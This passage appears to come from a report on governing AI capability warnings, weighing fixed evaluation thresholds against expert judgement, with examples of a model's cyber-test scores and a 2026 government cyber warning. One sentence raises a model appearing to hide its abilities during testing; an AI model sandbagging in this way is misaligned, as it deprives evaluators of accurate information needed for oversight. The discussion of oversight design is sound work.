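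Fixed thresholds are useful because people set them before they know who will benefit. A manager whose product launch is a week away can easily find reasons why a worrying result doesn't count. But a fixed rule doesn't account for faults in the test. A simple rule would count GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy as 12 successes out of 12, and an expert had to notice that a router had made the start easier. Thresholds based on a particular test also become less useful over time. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI could no longer be sure what the score meant.

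Fixed thresholds and expert judgement work best together if experts are freer to raise an alarm than to cancel one. Crossing a threshold would automatically trigger the agreed action. Experts could lift it within a set period, but only if they published their reasons and an outside evaluator agreed. They could also raise an alarm when no score had crossed its threshold, for instance because a model appeared to be hiding its abilities. This would produce more false alarms than a purely fixed rule, so it suits reversible actions.

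People may judge a warning too early. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued updates at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. At that point, the warning could have seemed like a false alarm. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The updates may also have prevented some attacks, making the warning look less accurate because people had acted on it.

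Signal owners should therefore record what they expected to happen and by when, and review this on the expiry date. If a signal has triggered five times in a year without any sign of danger, the owner should look for a better measure before staff start ignoring it. Actions that would be worthwhile anyway need less certainty. If the NCSC's December advice proves premature, most organisations that followed it will have installed updates sooner and retired some old equipment. A hospital that had disconnected its patient records because of the same warning would find that decision much harder to justify.
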